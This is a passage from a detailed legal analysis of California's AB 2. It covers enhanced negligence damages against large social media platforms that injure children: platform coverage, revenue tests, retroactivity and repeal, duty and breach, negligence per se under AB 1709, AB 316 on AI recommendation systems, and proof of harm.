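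Even though the state has settled with Meta, a family in California can still sue the company for negligence and, if it qualifies, ask for AB 2's damages. The California Attorney General accused Meta of designing harmful features that drive compulsive use, but Meta admitted nothing and the trial ended without a decision, so the family cannot use the settlement as proof of negligence. The family would have to prove negligence itself, with evidence about its own child.

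| | Who sues | Fault required | Remedy | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The injured child | None, but the product must have a defect or lack an adequate warning | Actual damages; punitive damages with proof of malice, oppression or fraud | The child |
| Ordinary negligence | The injured child | Lack of reasonable care | Actual damages; punitive damages with proof of malice, oppression or fraud | The child |
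| AB 2 | The injured child, as part of a negligence suit | Lack of reasonable care | The larger of $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times actual damages | The child |
| State enforcement | Usually the attorney general | Depends on the statute; willful violation in New Mexico | Civil penalties or settlement payments, and sometimes changes to the product | The state |

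## Which companies, children and cases does it cover?

AB 2 applies to social media platforms that take in more than $100 million a year when they negligently injure someone under 18. Most of the large services that teenagers use will qualify, although YouTube denies that it is social media. Families cannot use the law in suits that are pending on 1 January 2027, and in later suits they can probably use it only for what a company does from that date on.

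### What counts as a social media platform

AB 2 borrows its definition of a platform from AB 587, the California Legislature's *Social media companies* (2022), which dealt with terms of service and reports on how companies moderate posts. The definition is in Section 22675 of the California Business and Professions Code. It takes in any public or semipublic website or app with users in California that meets all of these conditions:

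- a substantial function of the service is to connect users so that they can interact socially with each other on it;
- users can create a public or semipublic profile for signing in and using the service;
- users can build a list of other users with whom they share a social connection there;
- users can post content that other users can see, for example in a chat room, on a message board or in a main feed.

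Offering email or direct messages is not enough for an app to meet the first condition. AB 2 therefore does not cover a plain texting app, however much teenagers use it. It also does not cover workplace tools that only a company's own staff can use.

Connecting users must be "a substantial function" of the service, but it does not have to be the main purpose. A service can have several substantial functions, so it can still meet the definition even if most people use it to play games or watch videos.

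Applied to the services that families are most likely to sue, the definition gives some clear answers and some doubtful ones:

| Service | What fits the definition | What the company could dispute | Does AB 2 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Profiles, followers, posts in a feed | Very little | Yes |
| TikTok | Profiles, followers, videos and comments | Whether watching strangers' videos is social | Almost certainly |
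| Snapchat | Friend lists, stories and public videos | How much of its use is private messaging | Almost certainly |
| Discord | Friend lists, shared chat rooms | How much of its use is private messaging | Probably |
| Reddit | Profiles, message boards, following other users | Whether people who gather around a topic share a "social connection" | Probably |
| Roblox | Friend lists, chat, games that users make | Whether social interaction is substantial or incidental to play | Probably |
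| YouTube | Channels, subscriptions, videos and comments | Whether it is social media at all | Probably, but the company will contest it |
| A chatbot service with a social feed | Profiles and shared posts | Whether connecting users is a substantial function | Doubtful |

Several of these companies have already acted as if the definition covers them. Discord, Meta, Reddit, Roblox and Snap all filed the reports that AB 587 required, according to *AB587 Revisited*, a 2024 review by the anti-hate organization ADL. A family could use those filings as evidence, but they probably would not bind a company in a suit under AB 2. Filing a report cost little compared with fines of up to $15,000 a day, and a company might fight the same definition much harder when it faces tripled damages.

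Roblox might also argue that it is a game platform. A different chapter on social media in the California Business and Professions Code exempts any platform "whose primary function is to allow users to play video games" (section 22589.4). AB 2 has no such exemption, so Roblox would have to show that it doesn't meet the definition of a social media platform.

AB 587 excludes some services, including those where users interact only through direct messages, sales or consumer reviews, but these exclusions are in a separate section that AB 2 does not mention. A review site with profiles and friend lists would therefore have to argue that social interaction is not a substantial function of the site. That should usually be a good argument, but it is less certain than an express exemption.

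The chatbot service is the hardest to classify. A teenager talking to a chatbot is not interacting with another user, so those conversations do not count toward the first condition, however long they last. If the service also lets her follow people, post her chats and comment on theirs, a court would have to decide whether those features are substantial or an extra that few people use. AB 2 does not require the injury to come from a service's social features, so if the service qualifies as a platform, a child injured by its chatbot because of the company's negligence could also claim the enhanced damages.

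### YouTube's argument that it is not social media

YouTube's lawyers told the K.G.M. jury that it was an entertainment service more like Netflix than Facebook, according to the Oman Observer's *YouTube argues it isn’t social media in trial*. They said people use it to learn to cook or knit. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube's claim to be an entertainment service was one of its core arguments during the five-week trial. YouTube also filed its AB 587 reports with a disclaimer that it did not meet the definition and was reporting voluntarily.

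The jury found YouTube negligent anyway, but it did not have to decide whether YouTube was social media, because Section 1714 applies to everyone. Under AB 2, YouTube would owe a child only the ordinary damages if it persuaded a court that it was not a social media platform.

Its lawyer Luis Li also told jurors that K.G.M. had watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, and its endlessly scrolling Shorts for only 1 minute and 14 seconds, according to *Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Such figures are relevant to whether YouTube harmed her, but they have little to do with the definition, which depends on what a service lets its users do. K.G.M. had posted 284 videos on YouTube before she left elementary school, which she could not have done on Netflix.

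YouTube's best argument is probably that a list of subscriptions is not a list of people who "share" a social connection, because a channel's owner may have no idea who its subscribers are. But followers on Instagram and TikTok are often strangers too, and a definition that left out those services would cover very little. YouTube could also argue that comments are a minor part of a service built around watching. A judge might accept this, although the comments, live chats and channels together look substantial.

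Other governments have treated YouTube as social media. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 applies to YouTube and Reddit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another bill. This is weak evidence that AB 2 covers YouTube, because Australia has its own definition of social media.

### The $100 million revenue test

AB 2 covers a platform only if it "generates more than one hundred million dollars" a year in gross revenues. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses money can be covered. A company below the threshold still owes ordinary damages for its negligence.

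The biggest companies' revenues are far above the threshold. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff reported that Meta had revenues of $200.97 billion in 2025, about 2,000 times the threshold. YouTube's advertising brought in $40.3 billion that year, and TikTok took in an estimated $23 billion in 2024. For smaller services, the wording leaves open whose revenue counts, where it must be earned, and in which year.

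Read literally, AB 2 counts only the platform's own revenue. Section 22675 defines a platform as a service or app, and uses a separate term, "social media company", for whoever owns or runs one. AB 2 uses only "platform". Suppose a company that earns $5 billion a year from other products launches a free app for teenagers, with no advertising. The app has no revenue, so on this reading the company would not owe enhanced damages for injuries the app caused.

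Other California laws avoid this result. AB 587 counts all of a company's revenue, even if social media accounts for only a small part of it, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *New California Content Moderation Rules Highlight Legislative Focus on Social Media Companies* (2024). The chapter that exempts game platforms counts the revenue of the business that controls the platform. Because both tests predate AB 2, a company could argue that lawmakers left them out on purpose.

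A family could answer that AB 2 makes the "platform" liable, and an app cannot pay damages. The law's findings also refer to "every person and corporation, including social media platforms". If a platform is a corporation there, it can be one in the revenue test too, and then all of the corporation's income would count. This reading fits the law's purpose better, because a wealthy owner needs deterring no less when its app is new or free. On the wording alone, a court still seems slightly more likely to accept the literal reading. Section 3273.90 of the California Civil Code uses the same phrase, so a ruling on that section might decide the question for AB 2 as well.

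Worldwide revenue probably counts. A platform must have users in California, but AB 2 does not say that its revenue must come from them. A court would have to add words to the law to count only revenue from those users.

It is less clear which year's revenue counts. AB 587 uses the preceding calendar year, but AB 2 specifies only "per year". A company might take in $60 million in 2028, when its app injures a child, and $150 million in 2030, when it loses the case. Section 1714.02 applies to a platform that "violates" the duty of care and "generates" the revenue. The use of the present tense for both verbs suggests that the company must pass the threshold when it is negligent.

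### Which children can claim

AB 2 defines a child as anyone under 18, and a 17-year-old has the same rights as a 7-year-old. The law applies even if the platform does not know the user's age. A girl who signs up with a false birthday is still a child under Section 1714.02, although a jury might consider the lie when it decides whether the company was careless.

TechNet and two allied groups, which opposed the bill, told the California Assembly's privacy committee that a company could ban under-18s in its terms of service, take steps to keep them out, and still be liable to a teenager who got in. They are right that AB 2 has no exception for this. But the teenager would have to prove that the company was negligent despite its efforts, and effective age limits would be good evidence of care. Opponents also argued that the rule in practice forces platforms to check everybody's age, which is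 part of their First Amendment case against the law.

The injured person must be a child when the injury happens but can be an adult when the suit begins. Senate staff also read the law this way. A plaintiff like K.G.M., who was 20 at her trial, could therefore claim the enhanced damages if the events took place after the law took effect.

Some injuries will begin before a child turns 18 and continue into adulthood. If a boy develops an eating disorder at 16 and needs treatment until he is 22, the later costs come from an injury he suffered as a child, and he can reasonably ask a court to include them in the sum it triples. If he first becomes ill at 19, AB 2 does not apply because he was injured as an adult, even if he had used the app since he was 12. Expert witnesses may disagree about when a disorder began, and the date could change the award by twice the child's actual damages.

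The child does not have to be a user, because the enacted law refers only to "injury to a child", although Senate staff once wrote of negligence toward "a child user". In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a Snapchat user was moving. Three young men had died after their car hit a tree at 113 miles an hour while they were using the app. Two were 17 and one was 20, so only the younger two would have been children under AB 2. If a similar crash in California in 2028 injured a 10-year-old in another car, she could claim the enhanced damages even if she had never had an account. Her family would first have to show that Snap owed her a duty of care and that its negligence caused the crash.

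Adults cannot claim enhanced damages for their own losses, such as a mother's distress at her son's illness, because the formula multiplies "the child's actual damages". School districts also cannot use AB 2 to recover three times what they spend on counselors.

AB 2 does not say whether the child must live in California. Families from other states often sue in Los Angeles, as K.D.B. of Mississippi did. A family like hers could argue that the company made its careless decisions in California, which has an interest in deterring such decisions.

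The company could reply that California courts presume a state statute does not apply to events outside California unless the Legislature says so, and that a child who falls ill in Mississippi is injured there. Courts also compare the two states' interests when their laws conflict, so the company could argue that tripling damages for pain and suffering would defeat Mississippi's policy of capping them at $1 million in most civil cases. A child who lives in California would face neither argument, so the first families to test AB 2 will probably be Californian.

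### Pending suits and earlier conduct

AB 2 does not cover any suit pending on 1 January 2027, no matter how long the suit lasts. This excludes the thousands of suits grouped together in Los Angeles and in federal court, but those families can still win ordinary and punitive damages.

A family that first sues in 2027 should not lose the enhanced damages merely because its case joins one of those groups, since its suit was not pending on the cutoff date. An existing plaintiff might try to qualify by dropping a suit and refiling it in 2027, but a judge could treat the second suit as the same "legal case". Even if the tactic worked, the enhanced damages would probably not apply to anything that happened before 2027.

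AB 2 applies "only prospectively". The main difficulty is whether it covers a suit filed in 2027 about a feed that injured a child in 2024, since the company's conduct predates the law.

California law has a strong presumption against applying statutes retroactively. Section 3 of the Civil Code, which Capitol Weekly quotes, says that no part of the code is retroactive "unless expressly so declared", and AB 2 is part of that code. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *McClung v. EDD* (2004), a law is retroactive if applying it would "increase a party's liability for past conduct". Using AB 2 to triple the damages for a company's conduct in 2024 would therefore be retroactive.

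The California Supreme Court's *Myers v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc* (2002) shows that the date of the conduct can matter more than the date of the claim. The Legislature gave tobacco companies immunity from certain product liability suits starting in 1988 and withdrew it ten years later. A federal court asked whether the withdrawal governed a claim that arose afterward but concerned earlier conduct. The California court held that the immunity still protected what the companies had done during those ten years. Justice Moreno dissented because he thought lawmakers had wanted the withdrawal to apply to earlier conduct, but he agreed that applying it to such suits would be retroactive.

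A family could make a weak but not hopeless argument that the law covers earlier conduct in any suit filed after it took effect. The Legislature expressly excluded only pending cases, and it would seem to have had little need to do so if "prospectively" already ruled out all earlier conduct. But the exclusion has another purpose. Many existing plaintiffs still have accounts and could otherwise have sought enhanced damages for what the companies do in 2027. Section 3 also requires an express declaration, and the exclusion of pending cases is at most an implication.

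AB 2's protective purpose also does little to support applying it to earlier conduct. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court applied a ballot measure on damages prospectively, even though its supporters had presented it as the answer to an existing crisis. AB 2's stated aim is to prevent injuries, and higher damages cannot prevent one that has already happened. AB 2 therefore almost certainly does not cover a suit filed in 2027 that concerns only earlier conduct.

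Many suits in the next few years will involve conduct from both before and after the start of 2027. Suppose a boy joins Instagram at 13 in 2025, becomes depressed in 2026, gets worse until 2028 and sues in 2029. A jury finds Meta negligent throughout and puts his actual damages at $900,000. If the jury attributes $300,000 of that to Meta's conduct before 2027, he would receive $300,000 in ordinary damages plus three times the remaining $600,000, for a total of $2.1 million. Juries do not usually divide one illness by calendar year, and Meta would probably argue that the boy has to prove how much of the harm came from its later conduct.

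Companies may also argue that they designed features such as infinite scroll long before 2027, so any careless decision came before then. The family can answer that a company operates a feature every day and can switch it off. Kuhl's view of a platform as a continuing course of conduct toward its users supports the family.

### The filing period and the 2035 repeal

Californians normally have two years to sue over a personal injury, under section 335.1 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. For someone injured as a child, section 352 of the same code delays the start of those two years until the 18th birthday, so the child can usually sue until turning 20. The period can be longer if the plaintiff had no reasonable way to discover the cause of the injury sooner.

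This extra time could lead families to miss AB 2's damages. A girl injured in 2028, at age 12, can sue for negligence until 2036, but section 1714.02 expires on 1 January 2035. If she waits until she is an adult, she will probably be too late for the enhanced damages, though not for the ordinary ones.

Suing before the repeal may not be enough either. AB 2 has no saving clause, which would keep the law in force for pending cases after its repeal. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a school district was trying to dismiss a teacher when the Legislature withdrew the authority it relied on. The California Supreme Court held that repealing a statute without a saving clause ends all pending actions based on it, even if a court has entered judgment and the case is on appeal. In *Younger v. Superior Court* (1978), the same court described this as a settled rule for any action "wholly dependent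 on statute" in which the judgment is not yet final.

A negligence suit would survive the repeal because it does not depend wholly on AB 2. Negligence is part of the common law, the rules that judges developed through their decisions. The enhanced damages are more vulnerable, because a fixed $5,000 per violation or an automatic tripling exists only under the statute. The California Court of Appeal's *South Coast Regional Com. v. Gordon* (1978) applies the rule to civil penalties and to "remedies outside the common law". If a child with $600,000 in actual damages wins $1.8 million in 2034, and the company's appeal is still pending on 1 January 2035, the award could fall back to $600,000.

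The family could argue that losing the higher damages is unfair, because the company knew about them when it acted. Lawmakers who chose an eight-year trial also presumably wanted the law to work for all eight years. A court might read the expiry date as ending the law only for conduct from 2035 onward. But under the cases, the Legislature has to say so, and AB 2 has no such provision. The timing therefore favors companies, which don't owe enhanced damages for anything they did before 2027, while a child may lose them for an injury that happened while the law was in force.

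The first verdict in the Los Angeles suits took roughly four years, and Meta and YouTube appealed it in July 2026. At that pace, a family that sues after about 2030 cannot count on a final judgment before the repeal. Companies will have a reason to prolong cases in the early 2030s, and they may offer smaller settlements as the repeal date approaches.

The Legislature can remove the problem at any time before 2035 by extending the law or adding a saving clause. *South Coast* also recognizes an exception when lawmakers repeal a statute and immediately reenact it in substantially the same form.

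## What makes a platform negligent?

A company is negligent if it owed a child a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. The judge decides whether the duty existed, and the jury usually decides whether the company breached it. AB 2 does not change either part of this test, so existing negligence cases about car crashes and broken faucets also apply to feeds and notifications.

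### Duty

Section 1714 already applies to companies, so a family does not need a rule written for social media. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the example of a suit in which two men accused Michael Jackson's companies of failing to protect them from him when they were children. A social media company that wants to escape the duty of care has to persuade the judge to make an exception to the general rule.

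In *Rowland v. Christian*, the faucet case, the California Supreme Court listed what a judge should weigh before making one:

- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm;
- how heavy a burden the duty would put on defendants, and how it would affect the community;
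- whether defendants can insure against the risk, and at what price.

The same court said in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) that judges should apply these factors to a whole category of conduct. A judge would ask whether companies that design features to hold children's attention should, as a group, be exempt from the ordinary duty of care, not whether Instagram should have foreseen one girl's depression.

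Several of the factors favor families. The U.S. Surgeon General warned in 2023 that social media could harm adolescents' mental health, so a company would have difficulty arguing that such harm was unforeseeable. Companies have stronger arguments about the connection between a feature and an injury, and about the effect on the community.

*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is a useful precedent for platforms. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old. Apple had sought a patent on a way to lock drivers out of such functions but had not built it into the phone. The California Court of Appeal still found that Apple owed the family no duty, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote, and partly because of what such a duty would mean for a very widely used device. The link is much closer when a child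 loses sleep because her phone keeps buzzing, since she is using the app more or less as its designers intended, whereas the driver chose to make a video call on a highway.

### Harm by other people

The general duty covers risks that a company creates. Normally nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which relied on the California Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The exception is when the defendant has a "special relationship" with the victim, who can then expect protection, or with the dangerous person, whom the defendant can control.

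In *Brown*, three teenage athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach. Their claim could go ahead against the sport's national governing body, which was in a position to control the coach, but not against the U.S. Olympic Committee. The court also held that the *Rowland* factors can limit a duty to protect that arises from a special relationship, but cannot create one.

The case against a platform depends largely on how the family describes what went wrong. Sending notifications at night is the company's own conduct, so the ordinary duty of care applies. A man who finds a 13-year-old on Instagram and blackmails her is a third party, and the company will say that it merely failed to stop him. Her family could answer that the company created the danger by recommending her account to strangers or by leaving it public. Documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal* indicated that one in eight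 Instagram users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances, which the Assembly committee's staff connected to lax privacy settings.

Companies can cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died after buying drugs from someone he met on a discussion site. The federal appeals court decided that the site's recommendations and notifications were neutral tools that had not created the risk, so its owner owed him no duty. The decision does not bind California's own courts, and its reasoning applies better to a feature that connects strangers than to one that keeps a child awake. Kuhl allowed the Los Angeles families' negligence claims to continue on the theory that the features themselves did the harm. Families suing under AB 2 will probably make the same argument where they can.

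### Breach: the example of night-time notifications

Judge Learned Hand expressed the weighing of risk against burden as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant who omits the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. California jurors do not receive the formula and rarely have the figures to apply it, but it clearly shows what the two sides are arguing about.

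Take again the 13-year-old girl who lost sleep over night-time notifications and became depressed.

*What the company knew.* A Surgeon General's advisory cited research in which nearly one in three adolescents reported using screens until midnight or later on a typical weekday. The advisory also linked poor sleep to depression and suicidality. Meta's researchers found that social media use which displaces sleep in adolescents is "negatively correlated to indicators of mental health", according to a lawsuit that the Assembly committee's staff quoted. A correlation does not prove that the notifications made anyone ill, as the company would stress. But the company had reason to suspect a problem, and a careful company does not wait for proof before taking an easy precaution.

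*A safer design was available.* The company could have muted the girl's notifications overnight by default, as others had already done. TikTok announced in August 2021 that it would stop sending push notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15, and Instagram introduced a setting in 2024 that mutes teenagers' notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The company could still have let direct messages from parents through in case they were urgent.

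The main cost of a safer design is lost advertising, since the engineering is simple. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*, a staff analysis of another bill, describes how more engagement leads to more ad sales and higher profits. Suppose an app has a million 13-year-old users, and muting their notifications would cost $3 million a year. If muting would spare one child in 20,000 a depression that causes $300,000 in losses, it would prevent $15 million of harm, and a reasonable company would do it. If it would help only one child in 200,000, it would prevent $1.5 million of harm, and on these figures the company could reasonably leave the notifications on.

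Expert witnesses would dispute the probability of harm. A jury might also give little weight to the lost advertising revenue, since it comes from the extra use that keeps the child awake. AB 2's tripling of damages does not enter the calculation, because the jury weighs the harm to the children, not what the company might have to pay for it.

Autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, is a somewhat harder case. Turning it off costs little, but users lose some convenience. A child listening to music, for example, may want the next song to start. A personalized feed is an even harder case. A company that replaced it with posts in chronological order would be changing most of what people come for, so a family would do better to propose a narrower change, such as a different ranking at night. Senate staff pointed out that a platform can program its algorithm for almost any result, including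 "fewer scary videos late at night".

The example also assumes that the company knew the girl was 13. If she had claimed to be 19, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have realized she was a child. A company that builds detailed profiles of its users to sell advertising will have trouble arguing that it didn't know. The argument will get harder from 1 January 2027, when a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the device or app store. Under that act, a developer that receives this information counts as knowing the user's age, even if it deliberately ignores the information.

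### Evidence of carelessness

Internal research is often the most damaging evidence, because it shows what information the company had when it made a decision. In one Meta study, 27.4 percent of girls aged 13 to 15 said that in the past week other people's Instagram posts had made them feel worse about themselves, compared with 14.6 percent of boys the same age. These figures do not establish that Meta was careless in designing a particular feature, but they make it harder for the company to say that it had no reason to look for a safer one. A jury would also want to know what Meta did after it got the results.

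Warnings from outside can serve the same purpose. The parents who sued Snap over its speed filter alleged that it had led to at least three accidents before their sons' crash. Complaints from parents, reports from schools and objections by employees are relevant if they reached someone who could have acted on them, though one vague complaint among millions would not show much.

Industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's cases, a tug company lost two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the company responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Social media companies therefore cannot defend night-time notifications just by showing that their competitors send them too. But if most competitors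 have stopped, a company that continues looks careless. Meta's settlement with the states, in which it agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access, could make rivals that don't do the same look careless.

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents a plaintiff from using precautions that a defendant took after an injury to prove earlier negligence. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix dangerous features. If Snap muted notifications a month after a girl fell ill, her family could not use the change to prove Snap's negligence, but they could probably still cite a similar change that TikTok made in 2021.

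Failing to warn can also be a breach. A reasonable company might tell parents that its app sends notifications overnight and show them how to turn them off. Another new law, AB 56, requires some platforms to show users under 18 a warning attributed to the Surgeon General, which must stay on screen for at least 10 seconds, according to the legal reference site Ungovr. The label could help a company argue that it gave notice of the general danger. But the label doesn't warn specifically about notifications, and a jury could reasonably think that a company that can remove a danger with a default setting should not rely on a 13-year-old to heed a label.

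### Knowledge and intent

AB 2 requires neither knowledge nor intent, although a company that knew of the danger faces a greater risk of punitive damages.

The findings in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026) speak of platforms "knowingly" causing injuries, but this gives a company only a weak argument that the Legislature meant the heightened damages for those platforms alone. The operative section refers to Section 1714, which covers ordinary carelessness, and the act's official digest describes liability for failing to "exercise ordinary care or skill". Lawmakers could also have copied the final text of AB 3172 to require a knowing and willful breach, but they went back to the earlier version.

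A knowledge requirement would have given companies an incentive not to study their products. The negligence standard weakens that incentive but does not eliminate it, because internal research still gives plaintiffs evidence that they would otherwise have to get from outside experts. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that its researchers not do such studies.

### Breaking another law

A family can sometimes avoid the argument about what a reasonable company would have done, by showing that the company broke a safety law. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The rule is in the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, under which a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

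- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the injury was of the kind that the law was meant to prevent;
- the injured person belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two and the judge the others, according to California's official jury instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025). The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The family is still suing for negligence, since the rule does not create a separate claim, and must prove that the violation caused the injury. A successful claim should therefore count as a breach of Section 1714 and qualify for AB 2's damages.

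The instruction can decide a case. In *Drury v. Ryan* (2025), a driver turned left across three lanes and hit another car, apparently after failing to yield. The trial judge read the jury the traffic law but refused to instruct them that breaking it raised a presumption of negligence, and the jury found for the driver. The Court of Appeal reversed, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Negligence per se instruction required where statute explicitly spells out the standard* (2025).

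Obeying every child-safety statute is not a complete defense, because a company could still be negligent in a way that no statute covers. But courts sometimes defer to lawmakers. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the California Supreme Court refused to hold an aspirin maker liable for printing its warnings only in English, because the government required only English. A platform that had followed detailed state rules on the feature at issue could make a similar argument.

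### AB 1709, the ban on addictive features

The law families are most likely to use in this way is AB 1709, another of Lowenthal's bills, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 2. It prohibits platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to a user under 16 (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). The term covers autoplay and most feeds that select posts using information about the user. Children can keep their accounts if the platform removes these features for them.

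Suppose that in March 2027 an app autoplays videos to a 13-year-old Californian, who often watches until two in the morning and becomes depressed. The autoplay violates AB 1709. The child belongs to the group that the law protects, and the Legislature's findings include depression and sleep disruption among the harms it was worried about. If the family also proves causation, Section 669's presumption seems to apply. The company's best chance of rebutting it would be to show that it had sensible systems for checking ages and that the device had wrongly identified the child as an adult.

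The fit is worse for notifications. LAist's *CA legislature passes bill on addictive social media for younger kids* (2026) lists them among the banned features, but the bill mentions them only in its findings, not in its operative text. The attorney general can add features by regulation, and Section 669 applies to regulations as well as statutes. Until notifications are added, a family suing over them has to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. So does the family of a 16- or 17-year-old, because AB 1709 doesn't protect that age group, though AB 2 does.

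A bigger obstacle is that only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can sue to enforce AB 1709. They can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. A family cannot sue under AB 1709, and it is less clear whether a family can use a violation as evidence in a negligence suit.

The closest precedent is *Das v. Bank of America, N.A.* (Manella, 2010), a California Court of Appeal case about an elderly man with dementia who had wired more than $300,000 abroad to lottery swindlers. State law required banks to report suspected financial abuse of the elderly, and the bank had not done so. The man's daughter argued that this made the bank presumptively negligent, but the court disagreed. The reporting law allowed only public lawyers to sue, and it also provided that nothing in it would "limit, expand, or otherwise modify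 any civil liability". The court took this second provision to show that the Legislature did not want anyone to base a negligence claim on the reporting duty.

AB 1709 has the first kind of clause but not the second. Manella distinguished earlier cases in which courts had used reporting laws to presume negligence, because none of those laws expressly ruled it out. A family can also point to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022, which the Legislature expressly barred from serving as the basis for a private suit under any other law. Lawmakers evidently knew how to write such a clause and left it out of AB 1709.

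A company would reply that the word "only" must mean something, and that a family which proves a violation of AB 1709 to win tripled damages is effectively enforcing that law. This is a serious argument, since the Legislature may have wanted prosecutors to decide which violations to pursue. But the family would be enforcing Section 1714 and would not seek AB 1709's penalties. On balance the family has the better argument, although no court has decided the point.

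AB 1709 may be struck down before a court decides this question. Meta, Google and TikTok filed three federal suits in November 2026 to block the law before it takes effect in January, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). If the courts strike it down, a family cannot rely on a violation of it, but the facts about autoplay would still be evidence of ordinary negligence. An older law, SB 976, restricts addictive feeds for all minors unless their parents consent, and in August 2026 a judge refused to block it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A family could try the same argument with SB 976, subject to that law's limits on who may sue.

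### Recommendation algorithms and AB 316

A company might also say that no person made the careless decision. For example, a recommendation system could learn from data that a certain girl responds to notifications at 1 a.m. and send them at that hour, without any engineer having chosen to wake her.

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, rules out one version of this defense. A defendant that developed, modified or used artificial intelligence cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, which probably includes most modern recommendation algorithms.

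AB 316 still allows the company to argue that it could not have foreseen what the system would do, or that something else caused the injury. The first argument would be hard to make in the girl's case, because a company that trains a system to get as many responses as possible, without blocking notifications after bedtime, should expect some to arrive at night.

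## What counts as harm, and how is it proved?

A company owes damages under AB 2 only if it caused "injury" to a child, and the Legislature did not define the word. Courts will presumably take its meaning from ordinary negligence law, which covers mental illness as well as physical injury. Causation is harder for most families to prove. They have to show that a platform's features can cause the kind of illness their child has, and that those features did cause it in this child. In March 2026, ten of the twelve jurors in the K.G.M. case decided that the family had shown both.

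### The harms that families allege

A person who wins a negligence suit in California can recover for all the harm the carelessness caused, including medical bills, lost earnings, pain and emotional distress. Financial loss alone usually does not support a claim. A boy who spent his savings on virtual gifts for a streamer would probably have no negligence claim, and neither would a girl who merely regretted the hours she spent on TikTok.

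The first three plaintiffs chosen for trial in Los Angeles alleged addiction, anxiety, depression, sleep disruption, eating disorders and body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in one's appearance), according to *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), a statement by Panish Shea Ravipudi, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Other families have sued over suicides, sexual exploitation, drug poisoning and deaths from dangerous online challenges. All of these count as injuries in negligence law, except perhaps addiction on its own, but each raises a different problem of proof.

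| Alleged harm | Type of injury | Main difficulty in proving the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety | Mental, often with no physical injury | Many adolescents have them for other reasons |
| Eating disorders | Mental and physical | Separating the effect of features from that of posts about dieting |
| Self-harm | Physical | The child inflicted the injury |
| Suicide | Death | Whether the child could still control the act |
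| Sexual exploitation | Mental and often physical | Somebody else committed the crime |
| Drug poisoning | Physical injury or death | A dealer sold the drug and the child took it |
| Dangerous challenges | Physical injury or death | Another user made the video |

In the last three rows, the company will blame someone else. A later crime or reckless act relieves a careless defendant of liability only if it was too unusual for the defendant to have reasonably foreseen. A company that has received many reports of adults approaching children will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such a crime. It has better arguments that it had no duty to prevent the crime and that federal law makes it immune.

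Suicide cases follow a separate rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal held that a negligent defendant is not responsible for a suicide if the person understood the act and had the power to refrain from it, but can be responsible if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. A family therefore needs evidence of the child's state of mind shortly before the death, often from messages and medical records.

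If a child dies, the child's estate can sue for losses the child suffered before dying, and the parents can sue for their own loss. AB 2 triples only the child's losses, so it probably doesn't triple what the parents recover, which is usually the larger part of a claim over a death.

"Social media addiction" is not a diagnosis in the standard American psychiatric manual, as the companies often point out. A family can usually avoid this objection by claiming damages for the illness that compulsive use led to, rather than for the compulsive use itself. The girl with the night-time notifications, for example, would claim damages for her depression and present her inability to put the phone down as part of the cause.

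### Emotional harm without physical injury

Courts were long suspicious of claims for emotional harm alone, because people can exaggerate distress and almost any mistake upsets somebody. California relaxed its limits on such claims in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A hospital had wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and her marriage broke up. The California Supreme Court allowed her husband to sue for his distress even though he had no physical injury.

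The California Supreme Court later narrowed when plaintiffs can recover for emotional distress. Under *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992), a plaintiff can recover for serious emotional distress if the defendant breached a duty that it had assumed toward her, that the law imposed, or that arose from their relationship. Distress is "serious" if it is more than a reasonable person could be expected to cope with. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), about families who had drunk water contaminated by toxic waste, the court added that the breach must normally also threaten physical injury.

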